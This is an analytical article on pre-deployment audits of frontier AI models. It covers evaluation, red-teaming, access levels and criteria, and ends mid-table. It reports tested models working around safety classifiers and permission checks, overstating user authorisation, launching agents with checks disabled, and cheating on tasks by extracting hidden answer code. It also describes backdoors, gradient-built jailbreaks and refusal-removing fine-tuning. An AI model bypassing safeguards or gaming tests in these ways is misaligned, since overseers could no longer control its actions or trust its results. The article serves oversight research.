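# Pre-deployment audits of advanced AI models and their place in national AI strategies

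## What a pre-deployment audit is

A pre-deployment audit is an independent examination of an advanced AI model, and of the company that built it, before the company releases the model to outsiders. The auditor assesses both against stated criteria and gives a reasoned finding. The idea comes from older trades. Accountants examine a company's books so that investors can rely on them, and laboratories test electrical goods before shops sell them. In AI, people also use "audit" for a week of testing by a government institute or for a consultant's questionnaire, and the differences matter once a law or contract requires an audit.

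### From training to release

An advanced (or frontier) AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The cutoff is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets it at one year behind the best performance on a broad set of capability tests, so an unchanged model drops out of the class as its rivals improve. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) also requires a frontier model to differ from existing ones in scale, design or mix of abilities, on the grounds that researchers understand new models least and that greater capability opens more ways to do harm.

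Developers build such a model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to continue text from a very large body of material, much of it from the internet. In fine-tuning, the developer adapts the model using far smaller sets of chosen examples and human ratings of its answers. Developers also add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, using filters to catch misuse, and limiting who gets access. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) point out in *Auditing large language models* that the stages overlap and repeat in practice. This complicates testing, because the developer may keep changing the model during the tests. Brundage and colleagues list mid-evaluation updates among the practical obstacles for outside testers.

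External deployment means making the model available to anyone outside the developer, through a product, an interface for programmers, or published weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour). Internal deployment is the developer's own use of the model for real work. It often comes earlier, so an audit done before external release can still come after the company has started using the model. Shevlane and colleagues thought that some internal uses might also need testing in advance, and gave the example of a coding assistant for AI engineers that could insert subtle vulnerabilities into the code it writes.

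### Evaluation, red-teaming, certification and audit

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Dangerous capability evaluations test, for example, whether a model could break into a computer network if asked. Alignment evaluations test its propensities, such as whether it would do so unasked. Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full capability. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps raised its performance considerably. Earlier tests without such prompting had therefore understated what the model could do.

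Red-teaming is a deliberate search for failures by people or programs acting as adversaries. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which describes an industry consortium's safety tests, classes it as exploratory evaluation, meaning open-ended work on new or poorly understood risks. Directed evaluation uses a fixed set of prompts sorted into categories. A red-teaming exercise with over 2,200 participants at the 2023 DefCon hackers' conference found many weaknesses in models and helped develop the hazard categories.

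A developer can do all of this with its own staff. If another body does it, the work is a third-party assessment. The international standards vocabulary in Electropedia, an online dictionary of technical terms, is slightly stricter and requires a third-party assessor to be independent both of the organisation that provides the object and of anyone with a user's interest in it. Under that definition, a bank that tests a model before buying it is a second party, even though it is independent of the developer.

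Certification is narrower still. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from the former world association of accreditation bodies, repeats the standard definition of certification as a third-party attestation about a product, process, system or person. An attestation is a statement, based on a decision, that the object has been shown to meet specified requirements. *Attestation*, a glossary entry from the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X, adds the standard's caution that such a statement carries no legal guarantee by itself. Certification needs requirements precise enough for a yes-or-no decision. An audit can supply the evidence for a certificate, but it can also find that requirements are met only partly or only under certain conditions.

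The international standard definition of an audit, given in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit*, is a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far the object meets the audit criteria. Auditors must not be responsible for what they examine. The standard allows internal audits that meet this condition, but a pre-deployment audit in the strict sense is external. According to Mökander and colleagues, internal auditors see more of the company, but they run a higher risk of collusion, and managers can ignore recommendations that threaten the business.

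An audit adds an independent examiner to an ordinary test. Independence depends partly on who controls the arrangements. In *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*, a submission to a US government consultation, Thornton, Schuett and colleagues (2023) argued that an AI company should not have sole control over whether an audit happens, who does it, what it covers, what the auditor sees and what the public learns.

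An audit also has criteria set in advance, so that the developer cannot change them after seeing the results. The criteria can come from the law, industry practice, or the developer's own safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards the developer promises. A company's own claims make poor criteria if they have little substance. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only to have thought about safety before deploying, a claim an auditor could confirm while learning almost nothing.

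A pre-deployment audit uses non-public evidence, such as test logs, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, records of decisions, and interviews with staff. It produces a finding that someone is accountable for. A financial auditor, for example, puts a professional opinion on record, and in the United States a public oversight board can discipline the audit firm for misconduct. Brundage and colleagues proposed a similar overseer for AI auditors.

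*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser definition, under which an audit is any formalised process for evaluating an AI model, based on a benchmark or a red-team exercise. The paper applies this definition to 20 published reports on frontier systems, by both developers and outside bodies, and scores how fully each report disclosed its context. Seven reports disclosed some information about the access and resources behind the tests, but none did so fully. Three disclosed some information about how the testers were chosen or who paid them. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report that scored zero may still rest on excellent work. But a reader of most of these reports could not tell whether the examiner was independent or what evidence supported the result, and the stricter definition defines an audit by its independence and evidence.

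### One claim, examined in three ways

An outside reviewer might examine a developer's claim that its new model gives novices no meaningful help towards a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of frontier developers, gives a nearly identical example in its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025).

An evaluation turns the claim into something measurable. The testers could recruit novices, split them at random, give one group the model and the other only a web search, and count how many complete a harmless laboratory task that stands in for the dangerous one. If each group had 20 people, and three succeeded with the model and two without, the testers could correctly report no statistically significant difference. But with groups this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from roughly 15 percentage points worse to 25 points better. The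 result would be consistent with a model that gives no help, but also with one that raises the success rate from 10 to 35 per cent. The testers could conclude only that this version, used in this way, produced these results on this task. A written test would be cheaper, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that questions about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology more than the ability to make a weapon.

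A red team tries to disprove the claim. Biologists and people skilled at getting round safeguards rephrase refused requests, break them into innocent-looking pieces, and try to assemble something usable. Success counts against the claim but doesn't settle the matter, because a virologist, unlike a novice, knows what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one. Failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone with more time or skill may still get through. Thornton and colleagues accept a failed attempt to elicit harmful behaviour as some evidence that the behaviour is absent, but not as a guarantee.

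An auditor would first check how the company defines "novice" and "meaningful" help, and whether it wrote those definitions down before it ran the tests. The auditor would also ask whether the claim rests on what the model cannot do or on safeguards that stop it from doing what it can. If the claim rests on safeguards, the auditor would also examine how the company protects the model's weights, since a thief who copied them might remove the safeguards.

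The auditor then examines the evidence. The Frontier Model Forum leaves auditing outside the scope of its report, but an auditor would need the three kinds of confirmation it describes: re-running key tests, reviewing whether the tests measure what they are supposed to measure, and following the reasoning from the results to the conclusion about safety. Suppose the developer's safety framework counts help as meaningful once it doubles the novices' success rate. The invented study cannot rule out a rise of more than threefold, so the auditor would find that it does not support the claim, even though the developer reported every number truthfully. The auditor would also ask whether the developer has withheld less favourable studies, and whether the novices used the same version that is about to go on sale.

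| | Evaluation | Red-teaming | Audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starts from | A task and a way to score it | An attacker's goal | A claim or rule, with criteria fixed beforehand |
| Best available conclusion | No large effect on this task, if the sample is big enough to show one | This team found no way through in the time it had | The evidence supports the claim, under stated conditions |
| Worst available conclusion | The model raised novices' success | Here is a way to get dangerous help | The evidence contradicts the claim, or is too thin to support it |
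| Leaves open | Other tasks, better elicitation | More skilled or patient attackers | Risks outside the criteria, and evidence withheld from the auditor |

A finding of "unsupported" differs from one of "false", and a developer could respond to it with a larger study. A favourable finding would not establish that the model is safe in general. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list its assumptions and to lapse when those no longer hold.

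### Hard cases

Suppose a government safety institute receives a model one week before launch, runs its own tests, and sends the developer a list of problems without saying whether the release should go ahead. This is a third-party assessment rather than an audit. The institute is independent and may have seen things that the public cannot, but it has not measured the model against fixed criteria or reached a finding. Longer testing alone would not make it an audit. Such assessments can still do a lot of good. According to Brundage and colleagues, tests before release by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found safety issues that developers then fixed.

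Shevlane and colleagues would probably have counted the institute's week of testing as an audit, because their definition of an external model audit includes independent evaluation that serves as an "input to a judgement" about deployment. One argument for the stricter reading is that, without criteria, a developer can cite having taken a test that it could not have failed.

A consultant whom the developer pays to work through a checklist may or may not count as an auditor. The checklist supplies criteria, and payment alone does not disqualify the consultant, since companies also pay their financial auditors. But the consultant's independence is in doubt if the fee depends on pleasing the client, or if the consultant helped to design what is under review. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing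 and $27 million for consulting, so the firm was in a position to audit work it had helped to shape. A consultant who attacks a misuse filter, reads the logs, and remains free to report that the filter fails is doing an auditor's work, while one who ticks "the company has a misuse filter" after reading the company's description has only checked a document.

A developer's system card, the report on a model's properties and risks that usually accompanies a release, is at most a first-party declaration in the standards vocabulary. Brundage and colleagues compare system cards to financial statements, which are what an accountant audits. A card may cite outside testers, sometimes without naming them, but it remains the developer's account of what they found. An outsider who checked the card's claims against the underlying records could make it the subject of an audit. METR, a non-profit that tests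 AI models, did something close to this when it reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own model. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest grade of their scale.

### History of the idea

Modern financial auditing took shape in the nineteenth century, when investors began sending much more capital across borders, notably to finance American railways. Testing before sale came out of a disaster in 1937, when a preparation of sulfanilamide killed over 100 people and the United States responded by requiring approval of medicines before they were sold. Both traditions have had failures. By the time of the Boeing 737 MAX, the American aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing itself certified 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

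Mökander and colleagues date the auditing of AI as a field of study to 2014, when Christian Sandvig and colleagues published *Auditing Algorithms*. Some later researchers fed an algorithm varied inputs and looked for harm in the outputs, while others examined how the company had developed it. Most of the systems they audited had a known purpose, such as ranking applicants or reading medical scans. New York City later required independent audits of automated hiring tools.

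Unlike a system built for one known job, a large language model can check spelling or help with a diagnosis, and its developer cannot foresee every use. In response, Mökander and colleagues proposed early in 2023 that audits cover three levels: the company, the model after pre-training and before release, and each application built on it. They argued that auditing applications alone is not enough, because developers remain responsible for foreseeable risks at the stages they control. They acknowledged that people disagree about what "fair" or "truthful" means, which leaves an auditor without an agreed baseline, but argued that an audit at least makes the choice of definition explicit. They also said that no audit before release could catch everything, and called for continuous monitoring afterwards.

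In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues, among them staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, focused on a narrower set of risks: harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Mökander and colleagues had also worried about discrimination, privacy and misinformation, as well as misuse. ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had already set a small precedent by testing OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before wider release for the ability to copy themselves and acquire resources. Shevlane and colleagues asked policymakers to make external audits mandatory for highly capable models, and to have auditors examine developers' risk assessments along with the models. They also warned that a developer could cheat by training its model to pass the auditor's tests, which they compared to the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

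In a June 2023 submission, Thornton and colleagues cited a survey in which 98 per cent of AI governance experts supported third-party audits of models. They added that there were not enough qualified auditors, that auditors lacked sufficient access, and that there were no established criteria. Two and a half years later, Brundage and colleagues judged that frontier auditing as they define it, with deep access to a company's non-public information, did not yet exist.

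## What auditors examine

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four categories of risk. Intentional misuse means that people use a model to cause harm, for example by attacking computer networks. Unintended behaviour means that the model pursues the wrong goal or is unreliable, and so harms its user or someone else. Information security covers theft of the model or of users' data. Emergent social phenomena include harms such as addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm.

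Auditors examine a model's dangerous capabilities, its tendencies, the safeguards around it, the security of its weights, and how the company makes decisions. They examine these because they cannot inspect a risk directly, and one risk usually involves several of them. For a terrorist to get help with a weapon, for example, the model must be capable enough to help, the filters must miss the request, and the company must fail to notice in time.

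### Dangerous capabilities

Auditors examine what a model could do, alone or for a person set on serious harm, if nothing held it back. To test this, they need a version without safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model, calls such a version "helpful-only".

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare expert talent that Anthropic regards as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. The evidence comes from both manual evaluations and automated tests. For CB-2, the automated tests of Mythos 5.1 included designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered shells of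 a virus used in gene therapy would still package their genetic cargo. Both are ordinary tasks in medical research, so a high score directly indicates expertise but is only indirect evidence of danger.

In cybersecurity, testers check whether the model can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The company nevertheless saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities. That phrase could serve as a criterion if "novel" were defined. A model that combines known techniques against a new target would meet the criterion under some definitions but not others.

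AI research counts as a dangerous capability because a model that is good at it could speed up the development of its successors, leaving less time to prepare safeguards for them. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 could not substitute for its research scientists and engineers, and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development, which would mean making a year's progress in six months. Separating AI's contribution to any gain from that of extra chips or staff would require the company's internal records.

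METR (2026) examined the question from outside, running five tasks on Opus 5.5 over ten business days, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic described the external findings as consistent with its own, but METR wrote that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in the company's policies. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November that these capabilities were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, complained in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's autonomy tests were already saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them, and that the company was relying on "vibes".

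### The model's own tendencies

Auditors also examine whether the model deceives people, exceeds its authority or hides what it can do without being asked to. Much of the evidence comes from staged situations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an in-house evaluation, which the company calls an "automated behavioral audit", that puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios.

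Logs of real use complement staged tests because they show how a model behaves in situations nobody set up. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers (AI models used as filters) or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. At that rate, a million completions could still include almost a hundred cases that an auditor would want to read.

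METR (2026) had more direct evidence to examine when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the model's unedited chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering, along with a "railfree" version of the model and written answers to a questionnaire. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task disallowed, to improve the score. This definition would make a fair audit criterion because two people reading the same log could mostly agree on whether the model had broken the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR added that prompt wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

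An auditor would ask for the counts behind a reported percentage. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Opus 5.5 tried to get round its assigned limits about 85 per cent less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. That could mean a fall from 20 runs in 100 to 3, or from 2 runs in 1,000 to fewer than 1. An auditor would also ask for the basis of Anthropic's statement that every attempt was of low severity and that the model had reported each one itself.

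Catastrophic harm is too rare to estimate by counting cases, so auditors have to examine an argument about the risk instead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its case on misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) as numbered claims. These include the claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. This format lets an auditor challenge each claim separately and see which ones the conclusion depends on.

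### Safeguards

Auditors assess safeguards by how much time and skill someone needs to get dangerous help from the finished product. A safeguard can fail because its designers never meant it to catch a particular request (a gap in coverage) or because an attacker finds a jailbreak, a way of getting a forbidden request past it (a lack of robustness). Anthropic tests coverage and robustness separately for cyber misuse, and both staff and outsiders attack the filters.

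Anthropic said it had not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Opus 5.5, which suggests a criterion for audits. To judge such a claim, an auditor would need the definition of "critical" and a record of how hard people had looked. Anthropic temporarily set the cyber filters with a wider safety margin while it worked to reduce false alarms, so they will also stop some legitimate work. If a criterion counted only missed attacks, a company could do well on it by blocking nearly everything.

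### The security of the weights

Stolen weights run without the developer's filters or monitoring. The thief could be a foreign intelligence service, an employee or, in some scenarios Anthropic considers, the model itself. Anthropic's sabotage risk report for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, includes a section on weight security, although the report covers only harm that comes largely from the model's own actions.

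The evidence on weight security is similar to that in an ordinary security audit. It consists of lists of who can access the weights, access logs, and the results of hired attackers trying to steal them. One possible criterion is that no single employee and no AI agent can move the weights off the company's servers without a second person's approval. The auditor could test this by trying to move them without that approval. The public report would have to leave out most of the detail because it could also help attackers.

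None of this applies to a model whose weights the developer publishes. Its safeguards also work differently, so Brundage and colleagues limit their proposal mainly to closed-weight models.

### The company's decisions

The companies that decide whether their models are safe enough to release also want to release them quickly. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or to sign off too early. An auditor would therefore check whether the people who can stop a release had the evidence in time, and whether they have ever stopped one. Meeting minutes, drafts, incident logs and private interviews would help the auditor find out.

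A suitable criterion is that no model enters internal use before the company has finished a safety review. Anthropic describes such a review process in its August report. The auditor could compare the date of the sign-off with the first entry in the usage logs. This check takes an afternoon and doesn't depend on any theory of AI risk. The same report also admits problems that no benchmark would have revealed. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists among its topics a case in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources while nobody was monitoring them.

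### Why the model, the system and the organisation are separate levels

The model is the set of weights. The system is what people use, which is the model plus its instructions, filters, tools and permissions. The organisation trains the model, runs the computers and decides who gets access to what. A finding about one of these may be false of another.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, which only vetted customers can use directly, relaxes some of those blocks. A test of the model alone would give the same result for both, even though the public can do far less with Fable than vetted customers can with Mythos. Opus 5.5 also behaves differently in testing and in the released product. When tested as a coding and computer-use agent without the product's extra safeguards, it refused a smaller share of malicious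 requests than any other model Anthropic evaluated. In the product, Help Net Security reported, Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8, so that model may answer when someone asks Opus 5.5 for help with an attack.

The clearest recent example of a problem at the level of the organisation is a gap in Anthropic's use of its filters against biological weapons. Anthropic began deploying models with these filters in May 2025, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. A red team attacking the public product could have found the filters working throughout those eleven months and missed the gap, because finding it required asking which traffic went through them.

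Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging the risk of the whole from only part of it, such as a single component tested in isolation. They divide the whole into digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices. They add that a model can cause harm even if no outsider uses it.

### One claim, from threshold to release

Anthropic's case that Opus 5.5 lacks CB-2 capabilities includes every step an auditor would want to examine. A model reaches the threshold if it can replace rare experts in developing a novel weapon. Anthropic ran its chemical and biological evaluations on Opus 5.5 and compared the results with those of Mythos 5.1, which it had already judged to fall short. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold. Anthropic concluded that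 these weaknesses limit Opus 5.5's ability to substitute for scarce human expertise.

The company treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, so it released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The card's executive summary rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" but gives no separate rating for the remaining biological risk. The decision to release the model implies that the company judged that risk acceptable.

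| Step | Can an outsider check it from the published text? | What only inside access would settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | Yes. Anyone can read the wording and compare it with earlier versions | Why the company chose or changed it |
| Test | Partly. A biologist can judge whether the named tasks bear on the threshold | Whether the testers brought out the model's full ability |
| Result | Partly. A reader can see whether the conclusion fits the reported findings and the Mythos 5.1 card | Transcripts, discarded runs, and how the company weighed each weakness |
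| Safeguard | Partly. The text names the safeguards the company promises | Whether they run on all traffic and how often they fail |
| Residual risk | No. A reader sees only that the company decided to release | The reasoning, any dissent, and what result would have stopped the release |

The assessment relies mostly on the comparison with Mythos 5.1, which is uncertain because Anthropic held its judgement on that model "with some uncertainty". Anthropic had already called the decision on CB-2 much less clear for Mythos 5, the model's predecessor, than for earlier models, and thought that a version of Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

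Comparing a new model with an older one is still reasonable. Mowshowitz accepted the method for Opus 5, provided someone had confirmed that a lower price and higher speed did not change the answer. But the method becomes less reliable with repetition. If each of five successive models scored 4 per cent above the last and received the same verdict, the fifth would score about 22 per cent above the model that was measured against the threshold. Opus 5.5 is only one comparison away from a measured model, but auditors should track how many comparisons have accumulated.

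### Who writes the criteria

Anthropic set the threshold in this example and has since changed it. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, a model met the earlier threshold if it could significantly help threat actors in general. It meets the new one only if it could functionally substitute for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz called this strictly harder to reach, and objected that Anthropic called the change a clarification in its system card but a revision in the framework itself. Anthropic can reply that the new wording tracks the danger better because scarce expertise is the bottleneck, though Mowshowitz did not believe this.

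The change in wording may have affected Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2. The company's statement about Mythos 5 and well-resourced attackers comes close to meeting the older test as Mowshowitz describes it. An auditor who applied the current wording could confirm the finding in good faith without mentioning that the earlier wording might have led to the opposite one. The August Risk Report also records an updated threshold for the automation of AI research.

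A developer that writes the criteria may also decide whether a result counts. A helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and measured the model's effect on simulated people instead of real ones. These are reasonable scientific grounds, but they would have been more convincing if Anthropic had recorded them before it saw the score, or if someone else had made the decision.

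There is still a good case for auditing a company against its own safety framework. The framework is public, it covers the company's actual models, and the company would struggle to call its own commitments unreasonable. It also gives the auditor specific commitments to check while laws remain general, though some legal criteria now exist. Such audits can also catch commitments that companies break unintentionally. Anthropic built filters against biological weapons and said publicly that it had, but for eleven months they did not cover its contractors. An audit comparing the policy with the traffic could have caught this much sooner.

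The objection to such an audit is that it checks only whether a developer has kept its own promises. A developer can hardly fail if it promises only to have thought about safety. Because definite promises are easier to break, regular audits of this kind would encourage companies to promise less.

Brundage and colleagues would also measure companies against regulation and industry best practice, and would let auditors define their own metrics and criteria instead of merely validating the company's choices. An auditor can also judge the reasoning behind a conclusion. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk at very low but not fully negligible. When METR reviewed the report, it had access to all the text withheld from the public version, and Anthropic asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. A reviewer with this access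 can report that a company followed its policy and that the policy is too weak.

This answers the objection only where an external standard exists. The same few companies set best practice, so if they all loosen their frameworks, best practice loosens too. There is no agreed standard for how much risk is acceptable. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and continued releasing models. One reader may take "low" to mean one chance in a hundred and another may take it to mean one in a hundred thousand, and both could endorse the rating. Brundage and colleagues themselves treat meaningful standards, with strong incentives to comply, as something auditing needs but cannot supply.

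Until such standards exist, auditing against the company's framework is worth doing as a minimum, provided the auditor settles in advance which version to use, reports every change since the last audit, and gives a separate opinion on whether the thresholds are strict enough. Without that opinion, a clean finding is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

### Whether social harms belong in scope

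Many proposals for frontier audits concentrate on catastrophes, as Shevlane and colleagues did. Brundage and colleagues use four broader categories. Addiction and self-harm fall under emergent social phenomena. Discrimination could come under unintended behaviour that harms third parties, though their description of the categories does not single it out.

The argument for leaving discrimination out of pre-deployment audits is mostly practical. Whether a model discriminates depends on how it is used. The same model may rank job applicants in one product and summarise contracts in another, and an auditor who sees only the model cannot know who will be refused a job or a loan. Qualified auditors are also scarce, and testing for bias would leave them less time to test whether a model could help someone build biological weapons.

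The developer chooses the training data and the fine-tuning, and these choices affect every application built on the model. Developers also already run relevant tests. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported results from a standard social bias benchmark and from tests of political even-handedness, election integrity, and conversations about suicide, eating disorders and child safety. An outside check of those results would cost little compared with a study of weapons.

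Pre-deployment audits should cover social harms as far as the developer controls them and leave the rest to whoever builds or uses the application. This fits the layered approach of Brundage and colleagues, who expect separate assessments for particular sectors and high-risk settings. A frontier auditor could check whether the model gives worse answers about some groups than about others, while someone examining a hiring tool would check whom it rejects. The auditor should report a separate finding for each kind of harm, because in a combined score good results on bias could offset a weak filter against biological weapons.

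## How much access auditors need

Auditors can check only what the developer opens to inspection. Researchers describe access to the model itself with three terms borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of what happens in between, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access is unrestricted, so the auditor can read the weights, follow the internal activity they produce, and retrain the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) added the term outside-the-box access for access to material beyond the model itself, including documents, training data, source code and the developer's own test results.

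Papers classify the same kind of access differently. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a white-box technique. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, and Brundage and colleagues class it as outside-the-box access. An audit report is therefore clearer if it lists what the auditor could do than if it gives only one of these labels.

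### What the model's answers can show

When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside auditors of leading closed models had, as far as the public knew, worked mostly from inputs and outputs. The paper's main objection is that such tests can prove a model dangerous but not safe, because an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. For example, a tester will miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, unless they happen to type the trigger. Ordinary black-box testers also cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it. And a developer that learns the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

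Developers can meet part of this objection without exposing the model's internals. Black-box access, as Charnock and colleagues define it, can include a version of the model without refusal training, a switch that turns off the filters, and the model's chain of thought. With these, an auditor can usually tell whether the model can't do a task or is refusing to, though the result still depends on how well the auditor elicits the model's abilities.

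*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access works whatever the model's internal design, carries less risk than deeper access, and shows how the system would behave in practice, provided that the auditor tests the system people will use and it behaves the same way under test. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google went further and claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues called the claim unsubstantiated. Even if Google is right about source code, the case for white-box access still stands, because a language model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights.

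### What a view inside adds

Suppose a model gives a particular forbidden answer once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who can only collect answers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. An auditor with grey-box access can calculate the answer's probability directly by giving the model the question and the forbidden answer, then multiplying the probabilities of each successive word. This works only for the exact wordings the auditor supplies, and a dangerous answer can be worded in many ways.

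White-box access lets an auditor search for weaknesses instead of guessing at them. The auditor's software calculates gradients, which show how small changes to the model's internals or input would alter its output, and uses them to build a prompt that defeats the safeguards. Such prompts often look like gibberish, so a human red team would be unlikely to find them. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running this kind of search on an open model, then trying the resulting prompts on the closed ones.

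Fine-tuning lets an auditor see what a model can do without its safeguards. Training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a model's refusals, so an auditor who does this learns what the model would do for someone who had stolen the weights.

Studying a model's internals can also give evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' biases. If no classifier could detect from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model would be unlikely to adjust its answers to the user's politics. A black-box tester could offer only conversations in which the model had not done so. But a classifier may also fail because it is poorly made, and Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect.

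Experiments since then give mixed support for deeper access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an earlier auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not. In another earlier comparison, lie detectors that used a model's internals only weakly outperformed those that did not.

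Goyal and colleagues' own experiments measure how access trades off against the number of queries an auditor may make and the computing capacity of the auditor's tools. They trained neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks and varied all three resources:

- To estimate how differently a small classifier treated two groups, more queries and a larger auditing network helped more than deeper access.
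- To catch a developer passing off the response to one input as the response to another, access to the internals was decisive.
- To detect lies by four open-weight language models, the auditing network needed only the first step into the hidden layers, and more queries and computing helped modestly. With kinds of lie it had not met in training, deeper access did not always help, but more computing did.

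A company that refuses to expose its model's internals might therefore offer more queries and computing power instead, at least for some questions. It is unclear how far this applies to audits of frontier models. The classifiers in the first two tasks were small, and the lie detectors learned from replies already labelled as honest or as lies. An auditor of a new model may not have such labelled replies. None of the tasks measured a dangerous capability.

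### Documents, staff and logs

A developer's records show what the company did, which access to the model's weights cannot. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to conduct interviews and see minutes, incident logs and records of computing use. If the computing records accounted for only 90 per cent of the company's capacity, for example, the auditor would have to ask what ran on the rest.

Records also improve the tests. Casper and colleagues point out that developers may spend weeks or months finding the right fine-tuning settings, and an auditor who has those settings doesn't have to repeat that work. Training data can reveal problems that no one thought to test for. For example, researchers who examined widely used datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

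Charnock and colleagues sort what a company tells outsiders about its internal evaluations into three levels. At the lowest, the company might only confirm or deny a statement, as OpenAI did for METR when it attested that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. At the middle level, the company describes its methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals. At the highest, it hands over full reports and transcripts. With the transcripts, an auditor could judge whether there was a contradiction instead of relying on OpenAI's statement.

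Documents cannot show how the model behaves, and the company usually decides which ones to hand over. Interviews help an auditor find where practice differs from policy, but staff may not know about a problem or feel free to mention it.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ in time, access, and how far the auditor relies on the company's honesty. The researchers stress that their cost estimates are rough.

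| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What the auditor takes on trust | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
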